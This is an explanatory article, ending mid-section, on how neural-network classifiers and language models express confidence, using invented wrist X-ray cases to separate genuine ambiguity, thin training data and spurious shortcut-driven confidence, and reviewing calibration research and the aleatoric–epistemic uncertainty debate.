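# Telling spurious confidence, genuine ambiguity and thin experience apart in neural networks

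## What a neural network's confidence is

A neural network is a program with many adjustable values, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the program turns inputs such as images or text into useful outputs. A classifier is a network that chooses among a fixed list of answers. It assigns each answer a probability, and people usually call the highest of these the network's confidence. Doctors and engineers would like to use that number to decide when to trust an answer, but the same number can arise in different ways. A network may give 50% because a question has no single right answer or because similar questions barely occurred in the training data, and it may give 99% because it learned a sound pattern or an accident of that data. Whether anyone can tell these cases apart depends on how the network produces the number.

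### From an image to three probabilities

Suppose a neural network classifies wrist X-rays as showing a fresh fracture, a healed fracture or no fracture. Its input is a grid of pixel brightnesses. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous layer into new ones, and the numbers in the last layer before the output are called features. A real network has hundreds of features, few of which have a clear meaning, but this one has only two: the strength of a dark line across the bone and the amount of new bone around that line. For this X-ray, their values are 2 and 1.

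Each answer has its own weights. The network multiplies the features by these weights and adds the results, which gives one score per answer. Let the scores be 2, 1 and 0. The softmax function, which Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, set out in this form, raises the constant $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each score $s_i$ and divides by the total:

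$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

| Answer | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh fracture | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 |
| Healed fracture | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 |
| No fracture | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 |

The last column is the network's predictive distribution, $p$. Only the differences between scores affect it. Adding 100 to all three scores leaves the probabilities unchanged; the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derives the same fact for a shift shared by all the weight vectors. Scaling the scores changes their differences, and therefore the probabilities. If both features double, the scores become 4, 2 and 0, and the probability of a fresh fracture rises to 0.867.

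The other common one-number summary of $p$, besides the highest probability, is its entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, which measures how widely the probability is spread. Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and largest when all answers are equally probable. The distribution in the table has an entropy of 0.832, and the maximum for three answers is 1.099. With two answers, an even split gives 0.693 and a split of 99 to 1 gives 0.056.

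### What training rewards

Training uses examples that each have a recorded answer, called the label. The cross-entropy loss for each example is $-\ln$ of the probability that the network gave to the label. If the label of the scan above is "fresh fracture", the loss is 0.41; if it is "no fracture", the loss is 2.41. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the average loss. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) remarks that it may not be obvious why this loss favours true probabilities, since it uses only one entry of $p$ for any one example. The reason becomes clear when the loss is averaged over examples.

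Suppose the training data contain 100 scans with identical features, 70 labelled "fracture" and 30 labelled "no fracture". The network must give them all the same probability of fracture, $q$, so the average loss is $-0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln(1-q)$. At $q = 0.5$ this is 0.693. At 0.9 it is 0.765, and at 0.99 it is 1.389, because the loss on each of the 30 "no fracture" scans becomes very large. Setting the slope to zero shows that the loss is lowest, at 0.611, when $q = 0.7$, which is the frequency of the "fracture" label.

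In general, write $p^*$ for the true answer distribution, the probabilities with which each answer is in fact correct or given. The expected loss then splits in two:

$$-\sum_i p^*_i \ln p_i = H(p^*) + \mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \sum_i p^*_i \ln \frac{p^*_i}{p_i}$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far $p$ is from $p^*$. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) uses this fact, known as Gibbs' inequality, to prove in one line that the true probabilities minimise the loss. For a truth of 70/30 and an output of 90/10, the divergence is 0.154, the difference between the losses of 0.765 and 0.611. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.116, so the divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense. Training cannot lower the entropy term, because it depends on the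 question's true probabilities and not on the network.

A loss is called proper if its minimum is at the true probabilities. Minimizing a proper loss yields those probabilities for an ideal network that can represent any function and has unlimited data, but this need not hold for a more limited model. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample. On a line, every point below −1 belongs to class 0, every point above 1 belongs to class 1, and points in between are equally likely to belong to either. The frequency of class 1 therefore rises in steps, but logistic regression, a simple classifier, can only fit one smooth S-shaped curve. The curve with the lowest loss gives probabilities that do not match the frequencies.

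Many large networks do give probabilities that match the frequencies, and a result by Błasiok and colleagues may help explain why. They prove that a classifier's probabilities match the frequencies exactly when no relabelling of its outputs would lower the loss. If the scans at 70% turned out to be fractures only 60% of the time, replacing 70 with 60 would lower the loss. A deep network can compute such a correction with a few extra layers, so thorough training should already have found it. This inference about training is a heuristic, as they acknowledge, and it requires the loss to be low on new data too. That requirement would explain why the probabilities of image classifiers around 2017 matched poorly, since those classifiers fitted small training sets so closely that the training loss no longer tracked the loss on new images.

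The argument also concerns the labels as recorded. If a hospital keeps only the majority vote of its specialists, scans on which they split 70 to 30 in favor of a fracture will nearly always be labeled "fracture", and the output that minimizes the training loss moves toward 100%. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) makes this point about methods that adjust a trained network's probabilities, which can converge on the wrong target when given voted labels.

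A trained network outputs only one predictive distribution for each input. With three possible answers, the distribution has two free numbers, since the three probabilities must sum to one, and both describe how probable the answers are. The output doesn't include how many training examples lay behind those probabilities or which features moved the scores, and the training loss doesn't require this information. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey by Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), therefore warns that high entropy can come from an ambiguous input or from a lack of knowledge, and that entropy alone cannot separate the two.

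### Calibration belongs to groups

A network is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 80 of every 100 answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. If a network classifies 60 scans with 90% confidence and gets 48 right, the gap is 10 points. If it classifies another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 26 right, the gap is 5 points. Its ECE over all 100 scans is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

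A classifier can have a low ECE and still be useless. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) points out that a predictor that always outputs the average is perfectly calibrated. If 30% of all patients have a fracture, predicting "30%" for everyone is calibrated but doesn't help identify who has one. A model can also be calibrated over a whole population but not over parts of it. Suppose a model answers 1,000 scans with 80% confidence and gets 800 right. If 50 of those scans show a metal implant and the model gets only 20 of them right, it is overconfident on implants, but the overall accuracy is still 80% because it gets about 82% of the other 950 right.

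Asking for calibration on each single scan runs into a philosophical obstacle, the reference class problem. The same patient can be a child, a gymnast and a person with an implant, and each group has its own fracture rate. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) argues that calibration within one chosen group therefore does not settle what a score means for one member. We can only use data to check averages over large enough groups, and *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) notes that two models may fit all those averages equally well yet disagree sharply about many individuals. To define $p^*$ for one scan, we have to specify what is being repeated, for instance the reading of that scan by many specialists.

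Calibration also holds only for a given population of inputs. In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, Haupt, Weiß and colleagues (2026) tested a fracture network on 1,000 children, half of them with fractures by design, and found that predicted risks broadly matched the observed rates. Even a network perfectly calibrated on such a group would overstate the risk in a clinic where one child in ten has a fracture. An output of 80% in the balanced group means that such an image is four times as common among fractured wrists as among sound ones. In the clinic the odds of a fracture start at 1 to 9, so the same image raises them to 4 to 9, a probability of 31%, but the network still outputs 80%.

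This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it meets in use. A new scanner or a blurred lens can also cause shift by changing the images themselves. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) measured how this affects confidence on ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs. Older networks were overconfident and became more so as the images got worse. Several newer ones, including ConvNeXt, were underconfident on ordinary images. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of these images with an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for the older Vision Transformer. Worse images also raised the newer networks' confidence relative to their accuracy, which partly cancelled their underconfidence, so their ECE fell even as they made more mistakes.

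The standard repair is temperature scaling, which divides all scores by one constant chosen on held-out data. (Doubling the scores, which raised the confidence from 0.665 to 0.867, is the same as dividing them by one half.) Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE on ordinary images to 0.016, but it raised the ECE of another new network, EVA, by 0.018 and 0.034 on the two most severe grades of corruption.

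### Reading a language model's confidence

A large language model also uses softmax, but its list of answers is a vocabulary of tokens, which are words and pieces of words. It produces one token, adds it to the text and runs again. An answer usually takes many of these steps, and no single output gives the probability that the answer's meaning is correct. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 ways to estimate that probability and sorts them into three families, which use token probabilities, agreement among sampled answers, or the confidence the model states in words.

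Token probabilities are the closest equivalent to a classifier's output. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the whole answer has a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Multiplying tends to give longer answers lower scores, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which is 0.6 here. The result depends heavily on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept five open models' answers to four sets of questions fixed and changed only that text. The mean token score rose from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answers. The answers' accuracy stayed the same, but the models went from looking mostly underconfident to looking overconfident in all 20 combinations of model and question set.

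Token probabilities also split one meaning over many wordings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". One can avoid this by sampling, for example by asking the model the same question ten times and grouping the replies by meaning. If seven replies mean Paris, two Rome and one Berlin, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found this measure well calibrated for base models, which are trained only to predict text, when they replied in a word or a sentence. Instruction tuning by reinforcement learning broke the calibration, and so did writing out reasoning before the answer. They extend the easy-gain argument to explain this, arguing that next-token training can remove a miscalibration if the model can tell from the question alone how likely each answer is, which it often can't do before it has written out its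 reasoning.

Finally, one can ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, intervened on a model's internal activity and traced the stated number to a signal that forms during the answer and is stored just after it. This signal accounts for differences in stated confidence that token probabilities do not explain. Stated numbers can still be uninformative. When Haupt and colleagues asked three models from 2024 to rate their confidence on wrist X-rays, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 90 out of 100 for 99.4% of the images.

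### Three wrist X-rays

The invented X-ray network from earlier now has only two answers, fracture and no fracture, and we assume it is well calibrated over its hospital's patients as a whole. It receives three scans, also invented.

Scan A shows a faint line near a growth plate. Five of ten specialists read it as a fracture. The network gives a 50% probability of a fracture.

Scan B shows a rare metal implant over part of the bone, and the training data contained two scans like it. Specialists who know the implant immediately agree on the answer, but the network gives 50%.

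Scan C carries the marker of a hospital whose patients nearly always had fractures in the training data. The network gives a 99% probability of a fracture, almost entirely because of the marker, and would do so even if the bone were intact. It also gives 99% for an ordinary scan with an obvious break.

Real X-ray collections contain ambiguous cases, uncommon features and markings that a network could mistake for evidence. Nagy, Janisch and colleagues (2022), in *A pediatric wrist trauma X-ray dataset (GRAZPEDWRI-DX) for machine learning*, published 20,327 images, of which 537 are tagged as having an uncertain diagnosis and 708 show metal. Text or single letters, mostly "L" and "R" for the side of the body, appear on 99.74% of them. These letters are probably harmless, but Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) reported a network that did rely on confounding information to detect hip fractures,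 in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*. The network that Haupt and colleagues found to be broadly calibrated was trained on the Graz images. Their result is an average over 1,000 patients, so it doesn't show how well the network's probabilities fit unusual scans such as A and B.

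## Three sources of confidence and doubt

The network gave scans A and B the same 50% for different reasons, and only one of its two answers of 99% came from the bone. The training loss already supplies most of what one needs to define these differences, because its expected value splits into an entropy and a divergence. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, use these two terms to define two kinds of uncertainty:

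$$\underbrace{-\sum_i p^*_i \ln p_i}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{genuine ambiguity}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p)}_{\text{epistemic uncertainty}}$$

Genuine ambiguity, or aleatoric uncertainty, is spread in the true answers. Tomov and colleagues contrast two medical questions. The first asks which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack. Insulin is the only correct answer, so $p^*$ puts all its probability there and has zero entropy. The second asks which medication suits type 2 diabetes. Several do, so $p^*$ is spread out, and a perfect network would have to spread its output to match.

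Epistemic uncertainty is the divergence of $p$ from $p^*$. One cause is thin experience, or too few relevant training examples to determine the answer. Tomov and colleagues list two other causes, a model unsuited to the task and accidents of the training procedure.

| Scan | Network's probability of fracture | True probability | Genuine ambiguity | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: faint line | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0 |
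| B: rare implant | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0.693 |
| C: marker, bone broken | 0.99 | 1 | 0 | 0.010 |
| C: marker, bone intact | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 4.605 |

Scans A and B have the same total, but it is all ambiguity in A and all epistemic in B. The table assumes that specialists see a fracture under the implant in B; if they saw none, B's two uncertainties would not change. The intact bone with the marker has the largest epistemic uncertainty, even though its output looks most certain. The word "uncertainty" is a little misleading here, since the divergence measures how wrong the probabilities are, whether or not they indicate any doubt.

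Spurious confidence has no term of its own in this sum, because it concerns the evidence behind a number. Suppose that fractured and sound wrists were equally common in the training data and that the hospital's marker was 99 times as common on the fractured ones. Given the marker alone, the odds of a fracture were 99 to 1, which is where the 99% comes from. Now the network moves to a clinic that prints the same marker on every scan, so the marker should no longer affect the odds. If one patient in ten there has a fracture, a network that could see only the marker should give 10%, but this one still gives 99%.

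A spurious pattern is a feature that is much more common with one answer than with another in the training data, but not in other conditions where people will use the network. A shortcut is the network's reliance on such a feature. Comparing how common the feature is under each answer distinguishes this failure from a change in the fracture rate alone, which would shift the correct probability even for a plainly visible break.

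Ambiguity and thin experience both justify doubt, and an output of 50% at least reflects some. A spurious pattern makes a network confident when it should be doubtful. Networks can also be confident about ambiguous inputs that contain no spurious marker. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "ambiguity collapse" for a sharply peaked output on an input with several plausible interpretations. If the network gave 99% for scan A, its epistemic uncertainty for that scan would be 1.614, in addition to the ambiguity.

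### What each source calls for

A million more scans like A would leave the specialists as divided as before. The hospital can report the split, or it can clarify the case by adding information, such as an X-ray from another angle. Questions to a chatbot often need to be handled the same way. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?", which has different answers in different countries.

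Scan B calls for more data, either from other scans with the implant or from a specialist who knows it. Scan C calls for a test of what the model's confidence is based on, for instance covering the marker to see whether the confidence stays at 99%. More scans from the same hospital would only confirm the pattern.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) concede in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that the source of uncertainty might not matter to an agent that has to decide at once. That seems right, since a doctor who must either splint the wrist now or send the child home can only act on the 50%. The source matters when the agent can also wait or ask. In *Justification and Defeat* (1994), the philosopher John Pollock allows a random choice between two equally good picnic sites. But if the evidence for two diseases is tied, neither is serious when untreated, and the wrong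 treatment does grave harm, he says the reasoner should record its ignorance and not treat the patient.

### The same 50% from 2 tosses and from 2,000

A coin makes it possible to calculate how much thin experience matters. Let $\theta$ be its unknown probability of heads, and suppose that before any toss every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. This starting belief is a uniform prior. Each head multiplies the plausibility of every value by $\theta$, and each tail multiplies it by $1-\theta$. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, the belief about $\theta$ has

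$$\text{mean } m = \frac{h+1}{n+2}, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n+3}}$$

This belief is a second-order distribution, a distribution over possible predictive distributions. Its mean is the probability of heads on the next toss.

| | 1 head in 2 tosses | 1,000 heads in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the next toss is heads | 50% | 50% |
| Standard deviation of $\theta$ | 0.22 | 0.011 |
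| Probability after one more head | 60% | 50.02% |
| Probability that the next ten tosses are all heads | 1 in 26 | about 1 in 1,000 |

The two cases are equivalent for a single bet on the next toss, but they differ once the bet covers several tosses or new evidence arrives.

If the coin is in fact fair, $p$ equals $p^*$ in both cases and the divergence is zero. After two tosses that is luck. Since nobody knows $\theta$, one can average the divergence over all its plausible values instead. The average works out as the entropy of the mean prediction minus the average entropy of the possible ones:

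$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_m)\big] = H(p_m) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p_\theta)\big]$$

Here $p_\theta$ gives heads the probability $\theta$, and $p_m$ gives it the mean of $\theta$. The result is 0.110 after 2 tosses and 0.00025 after 2,000. This quantity is the mutual information between $\theta$ and the next toss, the most widely used measure of epistemic uncertainty. The rest of the 0.693 is the expected ambiguity of the coin itself, which is 0.583 after 2 tosses and nearly the whole amount after 2,000. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the same contrast with a weather forecaster, who can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50% or quite unsure of an estimate of 20%.

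The economist John Maynard Keynes drew this distinction in 1921. In his account, the probability of a conclusion depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, while the weight of the argument depends on the total amount of relevant evidence. New evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. In one of his examples, one urn contains equal numbers of black and white balls, and another contains them in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing white is one half for both, but the argument about the first urn has more weight.

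Keynes also warned against identifying weight with a narrow spread, and the coin example shows why. After nine heads in nine tosses, the standard deviation of $\theta$ is 0.083. If the tenth toss is a tail, it rises to 0.103, although there is now more evidence. More data usually narrow the second-order distribution, but a surprising result can widen it. Keynes doubted that weight had much practical significance, and he saw no clear rule for when to stop collecting evidence. A century later, there is still no agreed way to measure weight, according to *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'* (Peden, 2018). Peden defends a measure based on the imprecision of the probability that the evidence supports.

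### When the link between evidence and answer fails

The problem with scan C is that the network relies on a marker that has nothing to do with the bone. Neither the balance nor the weight of the evidence reveals this. The network may have trained on thousands of marked scans, nearly all with fractures, so the evidence is plentiful and points one way.

Pollock calls a fact that exposes such a weakness an undercutting defeater. In his theory of reasoning, a reason can support a conclusion without proving it. For example, an object's looking red is a reason to believe that it is red. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the conclusion is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the connection between the original reason and the conclusion. If someone learns that red lamps are shining on the object, its red look no longer supports the belief that it is red. But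 the lamps are not evidence that it has some other colour, since red things look red in red light too.

In the wrist example, a second X-ray showing intact bone would be a rebutting defeater, while learning that the clinic prints the marker on every scan would be an undercutting one. Learning about the marker gives no reason to think the bone is intact, so the probability of a fracture should change from 99% to whatever the other evidence supports, not to 1%. That might be the clinic's usual 10% or, if the scan also shows a clear break, still close to 99%.

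In Pollock's account, a reasoner records which reason supports each conclusion, so a defeater has a specific target. A classifier's output includes no such record, so someone who learns about the marker must first find out how much of the 99% depended on it.

### Ambiguity depends on what one observes

Anyone who knew a coin's complete physical state could predict the result of a toss better than chance, as Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*. The entropy $H(p^*)$ therefore depends on both the question and the observed features.

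Suppose the hospital adds a side view to every scan like A. In half the cases nine of ten specialists now see a fracture, and in the other half only one of ten does. The average ambiguity falls from 0.693 to 0.325, and adding a feature can never raise this average. In *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating ensembles, Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues make the same point with house sales. A model given only price and floor area cannot predict which of two houses with the same values will sell within a month, but adding the location can explain much of the difference.

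An observation can also turn ambiguity into epistemic uncertainty. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives an example that amounts to two independent coin tosses and a sensor that reports whether they differ. Before the report, knowing the first toss would not help predict the second, so the uncertainty about the second is all ambiguity. After the report, knowing the first toss would be enough to work out the second. The probability of heads on the second toss is still 50%, so its entropy is still 0.693 nats, but all of it is now epistemic.

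Chatbots make such changes routine because they can ask for more information. Kirchhof and colleagues describe a conversation in which the user's question stays the same while the chatbot learns more about what the user wants. The doubt can be called aleatoric, because the text so far leaves a fixed amount of ambiguity, or epistemic, because another question could remove it. Researchers label such cases inconsistently. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues criticize a 2024 method in which Hou and colleagues measure how much clarifying a question reduces uncertainty, then label this reducible part aleatoric.

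The choice of model causes a similar problem. In the earlier example, logistic regression could not match the stepwise frequencies, and more data would not have helped. According to Kirchhof and colleagues, some researchers consider such leftover error aleatoric because it persists however much data this type of model receives, while others consider it epistemic because a more flexible model would remove it. The error is epistemic under the formula at the start of this section, because $p^*$ does not depend on the model. Tomov and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the model is flexible enough to represent $p^*$.

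Whether a pattern is spurious depends on the conditions in which the network is used. Suppose a blurred animal is equally likely to be a cow or a camel, and grass is nine times as common behind cows as behind camels in the training photographs. Taking the grass into account raises the probability of a cow from 50% to 90%, which improves predictions on farmland. On a coast where cows and camels both walk on sand, the background doesn't help to tell them apart, and a network that treats sand as evidence against cows will misclassify the cows.

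*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a survey by Steinmann and colleagues (2024), defines spurious correlations differently. Once the features relevant to the task have been chosen, any correlation between another feature and the answer is spurious, even a perfect one. In the survey's example, the task is to sort birds into landbirds and waterbirds by the birds' own characteristics. Waterbirds really do tend to appear against water, so that correlation is called world-induced. If only the waterbird pictures carried a photographer's signature, that correlation would be sampling-induced, an accident of data collection. Both are spurious for this task, but the background would be relevant if the task were to classify birds by habitat.

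The hospital's marker is spurious under this definition, even in the hospital where it predicts well. There is some reason to accept this, since the doctors there already know that most of their patients have fractures, and a network that only repeats this rate adds nothing.

### Is spurious confidence thin experience in disguise?

Scan C misleads the network because the training data contain almost no scans with the marker and an intact bone. One could therefore count spurious confidence as a form of thin experience. The rules "a break means a fracture" and "the marker means a fracture" fit the training data almost equally well, and they disagree only on cases that the network has hardly ever seen. Enough marked scans of intact bones would show which rule is right. This fits the view in *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025), which treats epistemic uncertainty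 as a matter of missing data, so the uncertainty would vanish after infinitely many observations.

But it matters where the observations come from, as Young proves with a small construction. All training examples come from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips. In a second region, every label equals a hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and has no effect in the first region. Anyone who knew the bit could predict the second region's labels perfectly, so the doubt about them is entirely epistemic. But the training examples carry no information about the bit, so the mutual information stays at 0.693 whether there are ten examples or ten billion. A single label from the second region brings it to zero.

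Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a sample-reducible part, which more of the same data can remove, and a mechanism-reducible part, which only data from somewhere else can remove. The boundary between them is gradual. If a small fraction $\eta$ of the training examples comes from the second region, more of the same data does shrink the uncertainty, but $n$ examples barely reduce it unless $\eta$ is at least about $1/n$. For example, if one marked scan in 10,000 shows an intact bone, a hospital that collects 1,000 marked scans has about a 90% chance of finding no intact bone among them.

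In Young's terms, the doubt about scan C is mostly mechanism-reducible. This supports the idea that spurious confidence comes from a lack of experience, provided "experience" includes data from other hospitals. It also shows why gathering more data can fail to help.

Another difference counts against merging spurious confidence with thin experience. An ideal reasoner in Young's construction would give 50% for the second region, because both values of the bit remain possible. Missing data explain why the network should be unsure about scan C, but not why it is confident. A lack of examples left the network at 50% on scan B, whereas on scan C it learned to rely on the marker even though the data barely favoured the marker over the bone. Counterexamples don't always fix this, since Steinmann and colleagues note that very large models may memorize the training examples that lack the shortcut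 and keep using it for the rest. The two conditions share some causes, but someone who finds a shortcut needs to know both where the missing cases are and whether the network would learn from them.

### When epistemic uncertainty is greatest

Researchers also disagree about which state of belief has the most epistemic uncertainty. Kirchhof and colleagues illustrate the dispute with a learner facing a yes-or-no question. The learner has narrowed $\theta$, the probability of "yes", to either 0 (the answer is always no) or 1 (the answer is always yes), and considers the two equally likely.

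Some researchers measure epistemic uncertainty by the disagreement between the remaining hypotheses. Here the hypotheses' predictions differ as much as possible, so the mutual information takes its largest possible value, 0.693. Under the uniform prior it is only 0.193, because many of the possible coins are nearly fair and the predictions for them are similar.

Another school measures epistemic uncertainty by how many hypotheses remain. Kirchhof and colleagues attribute this view to Wimmer and colleagues (2023), whose axioms make epistemic uncertainty greatest under the uniform distribution. By that standard, a learner that has ruled out all but two values has almost no epistemic uncertainty left. A further group looks at how much training data lies near the input, which the example doesn't specify.

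The effect of a single observation helps to explain the disagreement. One "yes" settles the answer permanently for the learner with two hypotheses. For the learner with the uniform prior, one "yes" raises the probability to 67% and reduces the standard deviation of $\theta$ only from 0.289 to 0.236. So the learner with two hypotheses gains the most from the next label and also needs the least further evidence. Mutual information measures that gain, so it is useful for choosing which scan to send to a specialist. It is a poor guide to how much evidence supports an answer. The count of remaining hypotheses is a closer match to Keynes's weight.

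Heiss and colleagues compare two groups of doctors: in one, each doctor says they are too unsure to make a diagnosis, and in the other, the doctors confidently give contradictory diagnoses. Both groups' opinions can average to the same even split, but Heiss and colleagues read the shared hesitation as aleatoric uncertainty and the contradiction as epistemic.

Whether scan A is genuinely ambiguous depends on what counts as the answer. If the network must predict what a specialist would say, the specialists' even split is genuine ambiguity. If it must predict whether the bone is broken, the split reflects something the specialists did not know, and a later scan might show that half of them were wrong.

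### Does the distinction survive its critics?

Kirchhof and colleagues list seven schools of thought about the two kinds of uncertainty and conclude that some of their definitions contradict each other. They also cite a 2024 study by Mucsányi and colleagues, in which estimates of the two kinds had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. These correlations are evidence against the estimates in use, but they don't show that the two quantities are the same, and in the coin example the quantities move separately. The coin example also shows one reason why the estimates are hard to separate. Someone who knows little about a coin also knows little about how random it is, so the expected ambiguity after two tosses, 0.583, is itself an average over every bias the coin might have.

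*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that two terms are too few for all the meanings researchers have given them. Researchers have used "aleatoric" for the entropy of the training data, the entropy of the data used for evaluation, the average entropy of a model's possible predictions, and the entropy that would remain after infinite training. These can all differ. They have used "epistemic" for the spread of a model's parameters, the mutual information, and how much the prediction's entropy would fall with unlimited data.

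Mutual information is only an estimate of that long-run fall. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that with few data it could be far off, even in models so simple that they could calculate every update exactly and knew that the predictions would converge to the truth. After a coin lands heads once and tails once, the estimated fall in entropy is 0.110. If the coin is fair, unlimited tosses will leave the entropy at 0.693, so the actual fall is zero. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, the fall is 0.368. The entropy can even rise. After nine heads in nine tosses, the predicted probability of heads is 91% and the entropy is 0.305, but if the coin is fair, further tosses will eventually raise the entropy to 0.693.

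Bickford Smith and colleagues keep the split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty. They show that it is well defined for any learning method once someone specifies three things: the loss used to score errors, the way the model learns from data, and the policy for collecting more. The loss determines the measure of uncertainty, which is entropy for a loss of $-\ln p$ and variance for squared error. The reducible part is the expected fall in that measure as the policy supplies more data. Because nobody has infinite data, they recommend estimating the fall for a realistic number of new examples.

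Other writers defend the distinction on similar terms. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, drawing on a 2009 paper by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, hold that it is unambiguous only within a given model of the situation. Kirchhof and colleagues also accept that the terms remain useful, particularly for choosing which examples to label, if authors say exactly what they mean by them. Young's construction shows why this precision is needed. Many papers measure epistemic uncertainty by mutual information and define it as the part that more training data would remove. In Young's construction, all of the uncertainty is epistemic by that measure and none of it is by that definition, so the two are inconsistent.

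A claim about scan B that met these conditions might be that retraining this network on fifty more scans with the implant would lower its uncertainty from 0.693 to nearly zero, with the image as the only input and entropy as the measure. A hospital could check this by collecting the scans and retraining the network. For scan C, the entropy of the output is already only 0.056, so predicting how far it will fall would miss the problem. The claim would have to be about the divergence from $p^*$ and name a source of marked scans in which the bone is intact.

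## What the output probabilities cannot reveal

The divergence of $p$ from $p^*$ distinguishes scan A from scan B, but a hospital that uses the network sees only $p$. To calculate the divergence, it would also need the true answer distribution $p^*$, and a hospital that had $p^*$ would have little need for the network. The practical question is whether a function of $p$ alone, such as its entropy or its highest probability, can replace the divergence.

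### One output, two different errors

Tomov and colleagues prove that no formula can do this in general. Their argument rests on three premises:

1. The estimate of epistemic uncertainty is a function of the output and nothing else, $f(p)$.
2. The true epistemic uncertainty is $\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p)$, which also depends on $p^*$.
3. Nothing restricts what $p^*$ may be.

Their Proposition 3.3 then states that for any function $f$, any number of answers $K \geq 2$ and any output $p$, there are two possible truths, $p^*_1$ and $p^*_2$, such that

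$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*_1 \,\|\, p) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{KL}(p^*_2 \,\|\, p) \geq \ln K.$$

To prove this, let $p^*_1$ be $p$ itself, so that the divergence is zero. Let $p^*_2$ put all its probability on the answer that $p$ rates least likely, so that the divergence is $-\ln p_{\min}$. Since $K$ probabilities that sum to one cannot all exceed $1/K$, $p_{\min}$ is at most $1/K$ and this second divergence is at least $\ln K$. The value of $f(p)$ is the same in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one of them.

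With two answers and an output of (0.5, 0.5), the epistemic uncertainty is 0 for scan A, where $p^*$ is (0.5, 0.5), and $\ln 2 = 0.693$ for scan B, where $p^*$ is (1, 0). No formula that uses only $p$ can tell the two scans apart, and neither can a second neural network trained on $p$, because both scans produce the same two numbers. For an output of (0.99, 0.01), the range of possible values is wider, from 0 to 4.605.

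Some of the possibilities the proposition allows may be rare. If a network is calibrated, the true distributions of all the scans that receive the same output $p$ average out to $p$. By the same identity as for the coin, their average divergence from $p$ is $H(p)$ minus their average ambiguity, so it lies between 0 and $H(p)$. It can be at most 0.056 for an output of 99%, but anything from 0 to 0.693 for an output of 50%. A confident output from a calibrated network is good evidence of a small average error, at least for scans from the population on which the network is calibrated. An output of 50% gives no evidence about the source of the doubt.

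### Why entropy works when each question has one right answer

The conclusion changes if we drop the third premise and assume that every question has exactly one right answer. Then $H(p^*) = 0$, and the epistemic uncertainty is $-\ln$ of the probability the network assigned to the right answer. Tomov and colleagues prove two theorems for this case.

Theorem 3.1 shows that high entropy guarantees high epistemic uncertainty. If the entropy of $p$ is at least $\delta$, no answer can have a probability above a certain limit, $\alpha_\delta$. This limit also applies to the right answer, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least $-\ln \alpha_\delta$. With two answers, for example, a 70/30 split has an entropy of 0.611. An output with at least that much entropy gives neither answer more than 70%, so its epistemic uncertainty is at least $-\ln 0.7 = 0.357$.

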